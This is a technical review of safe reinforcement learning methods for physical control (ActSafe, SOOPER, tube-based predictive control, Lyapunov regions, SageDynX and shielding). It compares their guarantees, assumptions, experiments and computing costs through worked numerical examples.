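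The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. It also guarantees that, after enough exploration, the final policy is within ε of the best one reachable in H expansions of the safe set. The required number of episodes grows as T⁶/ε². For T = 200, three state variables, noise σ = 0.1, unit bounds on reward, cost and initial model uncertainty, ε = 10 and a single expansion, the formula gives more than 10^13 episodes. The proof includes a factor of 1/σ⁴ that the theorem omits, and including it raises the number to more than 10^17.

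In the tests with Gaussian processes, ten episodes of exploration were enough. The pendulum incurred a cost whenever its speed exceeded 6 radians per second, with a budget of zero. A cart with a pole incurred a cost when it moved more than 0.5 from the centre. ActSafe incurred no cost while learning either task, but a version that used only the mean model and OPAX, which explores without safety constraints, both did. After exploration, ActSafe earned less reward than both.

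The planner estimated the worst-case cost as the highest cost among several simulated paths. It drew a new model error at each step of a path, but real model errors repeat, so the estimate can be too low.

As and colleagues also tested ActSafe with neural networks and camera images in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. Each episode had 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25. For the first 200,000 of 5 million steps, the controller collected data without any safety requirement, so these tests did not begin from a known safe policy. After that, ActSafe violated this budget much less than its competitors, although LAMBDA earned slightly more reward.

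On a cart-pole task with sparse reward, the constraint even helped exploration. ActSafe did well after 1 million exploration steps, whereas OPAX needed 1.25 million, probably because the constraint confined ActSafe to a smaller region, where it reached the rewarding states sooner.

### SOOPER

ActSafe has to certify a whole exploratory policy before running it, whereas SOOPER certifies only one more step followed by a return to a policy already known to be safe. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) call this safe policy the prior policy in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. It can come from a simulator or recorded data, and it has to meet the cost limit under every model in the initial plausible set.

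The limit d applies to expected discounted cost. At step t, the controller adds up the discounted cost so far, C_t, and considers an input u from its exploratory policy. It applies u only if

C_t + γ^t · Q_n(x_t, u) < d

Here Q_n(x, u) is a pessimistic estimate of the discounted cost of applying u once and then following the prior policy. The controller computes it on the mean model, adding λ‖σ_n‖ to the cost at each step. This penalty comes from the discounted version of the error bound. If the test fails, the controller follows the prior policy for the rest of the episode.

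If an input passes the test, the controller can still switch to the prior policy at the next step and keep the expected discounted cost below d. The same argument applies at every step, so the exploratory policy does not have to be certified separately. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays below d in every episode.

A large λ can prevent SOOPER from exploring, although it still has a policy to run. With three state variables, γ = 0.99, noise of 0.1, a confidence multiplier of 4.5 and costs of at most 1, the formula gives λ ≈ 12,200. Model uncertainty of only 0.001 along the path then adds about 1,200 to Q_n, although the true discounted cost can never exceed 100. The controller would run the prior policy from the first step and improve its model only along that policy's path.

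To plan, SOOPER simulates its exploratory policy on the mean model and ends the simulation wherever the real controller would switch to the prior policy. The simulation's final reward is a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would collect from that point. The planner therefore looks for policies that do better than the prior policy without triggering a switch. An uncertainty bonus encourages exploration and helps certify new behaviour, so SOOPER needs no separate phase of exploration without regard to the task.

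Wendl and colleagues prove that regret over N episodes grows no faster than Γ^3.5 · √N, where Γ is the information gain from about N log N records. For a Matérn kernel, this bound is sublinear only if ν > 3d, where d is now the number of state and input variables. Gymnasium's pendulum therefore requires ν > 12, compared with ν > 4 for SOMBRL. With an RBF kernel and all constants equal to 1, the bound falls below N only after more than 10^79 episodes. The proof also assumes that, from every state, the prior policy costs no more than the best safe policy. If this assumption fails, SOOPER may converge to a worse policy, but the safety guarantee still holds.

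The experiments used neural networks. On five simulated tasks, the researchers trained the prior policies on altered dynamics and then let SOOPER learn on the true ones. SOOPER met the cost limit throughout training on all five. Its reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that also met the limit. Each result is an average over 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit.

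The researchers also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The controller acted 60 times a second and started with a prior policy from a simulator. In tests with five random seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit. The cost of hitting a tyre was proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so slow contact counted less toward the limit than a crash.

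The choice of prior policy affected learning speed as well as safety. In a navigation task with a smaller goal than the one the prior policy had trained on, SOOPER learned faster than a method that braked whenever the situation looked unsafe. Two versions that learned their exploratory policy from scratch failed to converge within 200 episodes.

### Certificates for a run without resets

ActSafe and SOOPER both reset the machine after every episode, and neither guarantee concerns average cost.

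| | ActSafe | SOOPER | Average-cost certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit applies to | Expected total over T steps | Expected discounted total | Long-run average |
| Certificate covers | A whole policy | One step, then the prior policy | A whole policy |
| Resets | After every episode | After every episode | None |
| Proof of safe, near-optimal learning with Gaussian processes | Yes | Yes | None found |

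SOOPER's limit on discounted cost would barely constrain the later part of a long run without resets. With γ = 0.99 and costs of at most 1 per step, all costs after step 1,000 add at most 0.0043 to the discounted total. Wendl and colleagues name learning without resets as an open problem.

Long-run average cost has the opposite weakness. Early costs do not affect it, so a controller could crash repeatedly for a million steps and still meet the limit. To limit harm during learning, the designer has to consider total cost. Let B_c be the bias function of the cost. By the Bellman equation, running π for H steps from state x has an expected total cost of

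H · J_c(π, f*) + B_c(x) − E[B_c(x_H)]

If π has a valid certificate and the span of its cost bias is at most S, this total is at most H · d + S. For the pendulum, with d = 0.25 and S = 16.7, the bound over 200 steps is 66.7, compared with 50 without the S term. Each change of policy can add another S. Under NEORL's update rule, the number of changes is at most proportional to the information gain Γ_T, so the excess per step tends to zero if Γ_T grows more slowly than T.

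This argument covers only safety. A full average-cost version would also need a proof that the certified set grows to include a near-optimal policy when the controller cannot return to a starting state. We know of no published proof of this for Gaussian-process dynamics.

More theory exists for simpler problems. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) extends UCRL2, an algorithm for average reward with finitely many states. The extended algorithm satisfies the constraints throughout learning with high probability and has sublinear regret, but it assumes known transition probabilities. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) continues the work on average-reward constraints and cites earlier regret results for linear function approximation.

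An average-cost certificate also requires assuming stability. NEORL and SOMBRL assume that every candidate policy keeps the machine's energy bounded, which Sukhija and colleagues do not consider restrictive for engineered machines. But a safety test is often meant to find out whether a policy could make the machine run out of control. The certificate cannot be used to test this, because λ_n is finite only if the designer has already ruled out that possibility.

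### What a limit on average cost permits

One collision in 1,000 steps gives an average cost of 0.001 per step. At 50 steps a second, that is a collision every 20 seconds. ActSafe's Safety Gym budget of 25 per 1,000 steps is 25 times as high. That budget is reasonable for comparing algorithms in simulation but not for a car near pedestrians.

The designer can lower the limit, but the certificate then needs far more data. One collision a year at 50 steps a second corresponds to an average cost of about 6 · 10^(−10). Even if λ_n were only 1 and the predicted cost were zero, with noise of 0.1 the certificate would need the equivalent of about 2.5 · 10^16 records at every point of the path. Collecting that many records for a single point, at 50 a second, would take almost 16 million years. Certificates of this kind are useful for frequent, minor harms, such as wear or excess heat, but not for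 rare disasters.

For a fixed horizon, a limit on expected cost gives some protection against rare events. If every collision costs at least 1, Markov's inequality bounds the probability of at least one collision in an episode by the expected total cost. A limit of 0.01 therefore allows at most a 1 percent chance of a collision per episode, but over 1,000 episodes the expected number of collisions can still be as high as 10.

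Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, distinguish limits on average cost from limits that must hold with probability one. They add the remaining safety budget to the state, so the policy can act more cautiously as the budget runs out. This prevents many low-cost runs from offsetting a few very high-cost ones. But a total budget of 25 still permits 25 collisions in every run.

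Safety at every step is a stricter requirement than any positive limit on average cost. These theorems assume Gaussian noise, which gives every step a nonzero chance of moving the machine into any region of its state space. If some of those regions are unsafe, every policy has a positive average cost, and a machine that runs forever will eventually enter an unsafe region.

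## Keeping the state within limits at every step

A limit on average cost still permits an occasional crash. If a single crash could destroy the machine, the designer sets hard limits on position, speed or angle that must hold at every step. The controller can also use the confidence band to guarantee this. From the band, it computes all the states the machine could be in at each future step, and it accepts a plan only if all of them lie within the limits.

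### From a band to a tube

Let z_t be the state that the mean model predicts for step t, and suppose that the real state is within a distance e_t of it. Suppose also that, under the policy, the true dynamics stretch distances by at most a factor L per step, and that noise never moves the state by more than w_max. If f* lies in the band, then

e_{t+1} ≤ L · e_t + β_n‖σ_n(z_t)‖ + w_max

The first term is the existing gap carried forward, the second is the model's error at the predicted state, and the third is the noise. The regions of radius e_t around the predicted states form a tube that contains the real path. As in the earlier comparison of trajectories, the gap stays bounded if L is below 1 and can grow exponentially if L is above 1. If L = 1.1 and the last two terms add up to 0.01 at every step, the radius reaches 11.6 after 50 steps, so hardly any useful plan of that length would pass.

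This formula needs no bias function and does not divide by the noise level, so it can make better use of limited data. With a confidence multiplier of 4.5 and L = 0.9, model uncertainty of 0.01 along the path adds at most 0.45 to the radius. In the average-cost certificate for the crude pendulum, the same uncertainty added 1.89 to the bound on a cost that cannot exceed 1.

A tube can widen exponentially even around a stable machine. Suppose the state (x, y) moves to (0.5x + y, 0.5y) at each step. After 20 steps, any deviation has shrunk to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size. But a deviation can grow by 21 percent in a single step, so a tube made of circles widens by 21 percent at every step and is 43 times as wide after 20 steps. Boxes have a similar problem with rotation. If the state turns by 45 degrees and shrinks by 10 percent at each step, the upright box that encloses all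 possible states grows by 27 percent each time. Dubied and colleagues give this growth as the main weakness of earlier predictive controllers that used boxes or balls.

The problem in the first example goes away if the controller measures the size of a deviation as √(x² + 16y²), because every deviation then shrinks by at least 35 percent per step. The tube then consists of ellipses of one fixed shape, and its width stays bounded.

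### Feedback and the terminal safe set

The tube also has to account for the controller's ability to correct errors as they occur. Suppose the system is x₊ = 1.1x + u + w, where w combines model error and noise and is at most 0.1 in size at each step. If the controller applies a fixed list of inputs, the gap between the real and planned states can reach 16.4 after 30 steps. If it instead applies v_t − 0.6(x_t − z_t), where v_t is the planned input and z_t the planned state, only half of the gap carries over to the next step, so the gap never exceeds 0.2. The planned inputs then have to stay at least 0.12 inside the input limits to leave room for corrections.

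A plan that is safe for 30 steps may end in a state where a crash is unavoidable, such as a car travelling fast towards a nearby wall. Predictive controllers therefore require the tube to end in a terminal safe set, a region where a simple known controller can keep the machine within its limits forever. At the next step, the planner looks for a new plan. If it finds none, it follows the rest of the old one and then switches to the simple controller. This means a safe option exists at every step, which control engineers call recursive feasibility.

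In the example, let inputs lie between −1 and 1. The rule u = −1.1x, clipped to that range, keeps the state between −9 and 9 forever, since 1.1 · 9 − 1 + 0.1 = 9. The average-reward theory excluded this machine because the theory assumes Gaussian noise, but the machine is safe when the noise is bounded.

### Why Gaussian noise rules out certainty

With Gaussian noise, a machine that has to stay inside a bounded region will eventually leave it if it runs forever. If each step has a probability of at least p of taking the state outside, the probability of staying inside for T steps is at most (1 − p)^T.

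How much this matters depends on the noise level. Suppose the state must stay between −1 and 1 and the controller can always bring the expected next state to 0. With σ = 0.2, p is about 6 in 10 million, so a machine that takes 20 steps a second leaves its limits about once a day on average. With σ = 0.1, it leaves them about once every 10^14 years.

The designer can truncate the noise, which means treating any value above a chosen bound as a failure. For one state variable, the chance that noise exceeds σ√(2 ln(T/δ)) at any of T steps is at most δ. With δ = 0.01, this bound is 4.8σ for 1,000 steps and 7.1σ for a billion. The bound grows slowly with T, but no finite bound holds over an infinite run. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) truncates Gaussian noise in this way to carry a known result about bandit problems over to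 bounded noise.

Another approach is to allow a small chance of failure at each step and add up the chances. An allowance of 0.0001 per step gives at most a 10 percent chance of failure over 1,000 steps. For an unlimited run, the allowances have to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. With Gaussian disturbances, no controller can stay within such shrinking allowances forever, because the actual chance of failure at each step does not shrink with them.

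If the noise really is bounded, the guarantee is stronger because it covers a run of any length. With probability at least 1 − δ, the band contains f* and the state stays within its limits throughout. But the earlier bound on average-reward error doesn't work with bounded noise such as a truncated normal. Shifting that distribution puts some probability where the original has none, which makes the chi-squared distance between them infinite. A designer who wants both guarantees can use Gaussian noise for the reward and, over a run of known length, count any disturbance above the assumed noise limit as a failure of the safety guarantee.

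### Lyapunov regions and early predictive control

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) avoids the problem of noise in the dynamics by assuming that they are deterministic and only the measurements are noisy. It uses a Lyapunov function v that is zero at a target state and positive elsewhere. If v falls at every step that starts in the region where v(x) ≤ c, the machine never leaves that region and eventually reaches the target.

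The Gaussian process gives an upper bound on v at the next state:

v(next state) ≤ v(μ_n(x, u)) + L_v β_n σ_n(x, u)

where L_v is the largest change in v per unit of distance and σ_n is the sum of the standard deviations over all state components. The region is safe if this upper bound is below v(x) throughout. A computer cannot check infinitely many states, so it checks a grid and demands an extra decrease to cover the gaps. The algorithm starts from a policy that is safe in a small region, takes measurements there, and then improves the policy and enlarges the region together. In simulation, Berkenkamp and colleagues improved a neural-network policy for an inverted pendulum without the pendulum ever falling.

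The grid makes the method require much more computation in higher dimensions. If every state is within τ of a grid point and all the Lipschitz constants are 1, the upper bound on v has to fall by more than 3τ. Suppose v falls by 0.03 and each state variable ranges from −1 to 1. The grid then needs about 40,000 points for two variables and about 26 billion for four. The test also fails very close to the target, where v is smaller than the required decrease, so the designer has to know in advance that a small region there is safe.

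Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues developed a predictive controller in 2018 and 2019 that certifies only the path it is about to take. It surrounds the planned path with ellipsoids and requires every plan to end with a safe return. To compute the ellipsoids, the controller approximates the learned dynamics by a linear model at each step and adds a bound on the approximation error. These errors accumulate. When Dubied and colleagues applied the method to a simulated quadrotor, the ellipsoids grew exponentially and the calculation failed after about one second of predicted flight.

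### A tube described by one number

Dubied and colleagues describe the tube at each moment by one number, its radius e, whereas an ellipsoid for the quadrotor's six state variables would need 21. Their model combines known physics with an unknown function g, and they use the Gaussian process to learn only g. Before the machine runs, they compute a feedback rule and a contraction metric, a measure of distance that can vary with the state. Under the feedback rule, the distance between two copies of the machine shrinks at rate ρ for every slope that g could have.

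In continuous time, the radius then follows

de/dt = −(ρ − L_G) · e + G_M · β_nσ_n(z) + E_M

where z is the planned state, G_M converts errors in g into distance, and E_M is the effect of the largest disturbance. The constant L_G allows for the difference between g at the real state and g at the planned state. The planner simulates this equation alongside the planned path and keeps the path away from each limit by a margin proportional to e. A route through uncertain territory has a wider tube, so the planner can take it only where there is enough room.

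L_G makes the tube wider than necessary. The contraction metric already covers every slope g may have, and interpolating differently between the planned and real states in the proof gives the same equation without L_G. If ρ is 1, L_G is 0.5 and the other two terms add up to 0.05, the tube radius settles at 0.1 with the published equation and at 0.05 without L_G.

Learning during the run can also break recursive feasibility. New data narrow the band but also move its centre, so part of the new band can lie outside the old one, and a plan that passed the constraint check before the update may fail it afterwards. Dubied and colleagues keep several of the earlier Gaussian processes and use the intersection of their bands, which can never grow. The planner can also use any weighted combination of their means as its prediction, including the combination behind the previous plan. The old plan therefore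 remains available after every update.

The theorem guarantees, with a probability the designer chooses, that the state stays within all limits at all times and the planned path converges to the target. The real state ends up within the tube's final radius of the target. The theorem assumes bounded disturbances, known bounds on the norm and slope of g, and a contraction metric, which the standard computation may fail to find.

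In the test, the simulated quadrotor flew over a hill whose surface changed the lift in an unknown way. The Gaussian process started with 52 measurements and gained one at every step. With this online learning, the quadrotor reached the terminal set 6 percent sooner and had a 9 percent lower tracking cost than with the same controller without it. The researchers set β_n to 3, took the slope bounds from the true function and let the solver relax the constraints when it could not satisfy them, so the test measures the method's performance but does not check the guarantee.

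The controller is also too slow for a real quadrotor. One iteration of the optimiser took 89 milliseconds with online learning and 51 without. The controller acts every 150 milliseconds, which leaves time for only one iteration with learning or two without, but the researchers allowed up to 50.

### Exploring within limits and without resets

Prajapat and colleagues enforce hard limits while exploring in a single run without resets. Their method requires every plan to respect the limits and end in a safe set under all plausible dynamics and all allowed noise. Among these plans, the controller searches for one that would visit an uncertain state under at least one plausible model.

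The controller may miss the uncertain state because it does not know the dynamics. The proof's central argument is that the controller learns something either way. If the real path stays close to the planned one, it passes near the uncertain state. If it moves far away, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the path, and the measurement taken there is informative.

To guarantee a measurement where the band is at least ε_c wide, the planner has to aim for a state where the band is at least ε_d wide, with

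ε_d = ε_c + L_w · (1 + (L + L_w) + … + (L + L_w)^(H−1)) · (ε_c + w_max)

Here L_w is the largest change in the band's width per unit of distance, and H is the length of the plan. With H = 31, L_w = 0.1, and ε_c and w_max both equal to 0.001, ε_d is about 0.003 if L = 0.8 and 0.037 if L = 1. In the second case, about 0.018 would remain even if ε_c were zero. Exploration stops when no safe plan reaches a state above the threshold ε_d, so noise limits how accurately the method is guaranteed to learn.

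To avoid wasting time on states that do not matter for the task, the full algorithm, SageDynX, compares two estimates of the reward over the next H steps. The optimistic estimate is the highest reward under any plausible model, and the pessimistic estimate is a reward that some safe plan can guarantee. The controller stops exploring when the two estimates are close enough. Until then, it follows a safe plan to an informative state, updates the model and replans from there, always with a safe way back that it rarely needs to take.

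The pessimistic estimate subtracts a penalty for model error, and the published formula for that penalty has an indexing mistake. It multiplies the uncertainty at step i by L^i, but the exponent should be h − 1 − i, because an error made at step i has h − 1 − i further steps to grow before step h. If L is above 1 and most of the uncertainty comes early in the plan, the published penalty is too small to guarantee a lower bound on the reward.

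The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the state always stays within its limits, exploration ends after a finite number of plans, and the final policy is nearly optimal. For plans of 31 steps, with σ and ε_c both equal to 0.001, the theorem's upper bound on the number of plans is more than 14 million. The controller must also start with a model of the dynamics that is accurate to within ε_c throughout the safe set, and it must be able to steer the machine between any two states in that set.

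The theorem guarantees near-optimal total reward over H steps, not near-optimal long-run average reward, and it compares the controller only with policies that return to the safe set by the end of those steps. For example, if a pendulum's safe set surrounds the hanging position, the best such policy has to swing the rod up and bring it down again. The comparison also excludes safe policies that the controller could reach only by first trying unsafe ones. Prajapat and colleagues say that an infinite-horizon version would need more advanced tools.

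A long horizon can also weaken the result considerably, because the constants grow exponentially with H when L is above 1. Kakade and colleagues used Gaussian noise to get polynomial growth for episodic learning, but their approach does not help here because a hard limit has to hold for each path.

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX in simulation on a pendulum, a drone tracing a heart shape and a car on an oval track. They measured regret as the distance from the path of a controller that knew the true dynamics. On the drone and the car, SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of two alternatives, one that never updated its model and one that explored for a fixed period before starting the task. Neither the drone nor the car violated a limit. Computing a sequence of inputs for the car took 32 milliseconds on average, about half of its 60-millisecond time step.

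The tested controller checked each plan on a finite sample of models, 15 for the drone and car and 50 for the pendulum. The theory requires an extra safety margin to cover the models between the sampled ones, but the researchers left it out and chose the sample size by experiment. They also planned fixed sequences of inputs instead of feedback rules. Only the pendulum model used an RBF kernel. The other two models were combinations of 21 and 9 chosen features, which are much easier to learn from a short run.

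### Shielding a learned policy

A shield checks each action chosen by an ordinary learned policy before the machine carries it out. Goodall and Belardinelli simulate the proposed action for one step, followed by up to N steps of a trusted backup controller. The shield allows the action if, with high probability, the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a region that the backup controller never leaves. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

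The prediction uses PILCO's method of carrying uncertainty through several steps. At each step, the shield approximates the distribution of the state by a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance, and draws an ellipsoid around it. This takes much less computation than sampling, which would need about 46,000 simulated paths for each action with a permitted failure chance of 0.0001 per check.

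The guarantee is based on the sum of these chances over the run. The stated probability of safety is at least 0.98 for episodes of 200 steps and at least 0.90 for 1,000 steps. For an unlimited run, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest allowances inversely proportional to the square of the step number. If the total allowance is 0.01, their formula leaves about 10^(−15) for the millionth step. The ellipsoid must then extend about 7.9 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 3.7 for an allowance of 0.0001.

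These stated probabilities are too high. The shield sets the ellipsoid's size from the normal distribution of a single variable, but the default setting of 3.82 standard deviations covers only 99.4 percent of a normal distribution in four dimensions. The single-variable calculation is correct for one straight limit, but a recovery path must respect several limits at every step, and the shield allows the full failure probability for each. Four limits over 20 steps make 80 conditions, and dividing the allowed failure probability of 0.0001 among them would raise the required distance only from 3.7 to 4.7 standard deviations.

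The proof also assumes that the predicted states are close to normally distributed. Goodall and Belardinelli tested this assumption with 5,000 samples per step. It mostly held for the cart with a pole and the car in the valley, but in the obstacle-avoidance tasks it failed at every step from 12 to 20. A test with that many samples detects small deviations, but even these can matter when the guarantee depends on events with a probability of 0.0001.

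On seven of the ten test tasks, the trained controllers with the shield earned or tied for the highest reward among the methods without violations. The learned policies were still unsafe on their own at the end of training, so the shield has to stay permanently.

The method relies on a good backup controller. Goodall and Belardinelli designed theirs from linear approximations of the simulators' equations, so the dynamics were not entirely unknown. For the Hopper robot, this controller could keep the robot upright only in a very small region. The shield rejected the learned policy's action at every step, and the robot stood still for the whole episode. It earned the full reward of 1,000 for staying upright and nothing for moving forward.

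### The costs of caution

The three recent methods differ in what they require from the designer. The timings in the last row come from different tasks and computers, so they are only roughly comparable.

| | Dubied and colleagues | SageDynX | Shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbances | Bounded | Bounded | Bounded, plus Gaussian sensor noise |
| Needed in advance | Contraction metric, slope bounds | Safe set with nearly known dynamics | Backup controller and its safe region |
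| Chance of a violation | Fixed for the whole run | Fixed for the whole run | Adds up over the steps |
| Guarantee on performance | Planned path converges to the target | Near-optimal reward over H steps | None |
| Computing time | 89 ms per iteration | 32 ms per plan | 1.7 s per action |

The shield's runtime is for a cart-pole system with 1,000 records and 20 recovery steps. It would be 33 times too slow to keep up with the 20 steps per second of Gymnasium's pendulum. Sampling 5,000 paths instead took 36 seconds. The runtime grows roughly in proportion to the number of recovery steps, but using fewer steps gives the backup controller less time to reach safety, so the shield rejects more actions.

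Worst-case noise bounds also cause excess caution. Take the system x₊ = 0.9x + w, with noise truncated at 4.8σ. A tube must allow for the largest disturbance occurring at every step in the same direction, so noise alone gives it a radius of 48σ, although the state's standard deviation is only 2.3σ. More data narrow the part of the tube due to model error but not the part due to noise. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds may be too conservative and suggest replacing them with weaker, probabilistic guarantees.

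Shielding can also greatly reduce reward. In one version of the cart-pole task, the cart had to keep moving at a target speed without dropping the pole. The shielded controller earned a reward of 31 with no violations. Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding, which used the exact dynamics and ran without noise, earned 65, also with no violations. Constrained Policy Optimization, which limits only the expected cost, earned 152, but only 98 percent of its episodes were safe.

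The shield's interventions are part of the controller's behaviour, so they affect its average reward J. A simulation of the learned policy alone may predict a high reward from actions that the shield would never allow. A useful prediction of J requires simulating the policy and the shield together.
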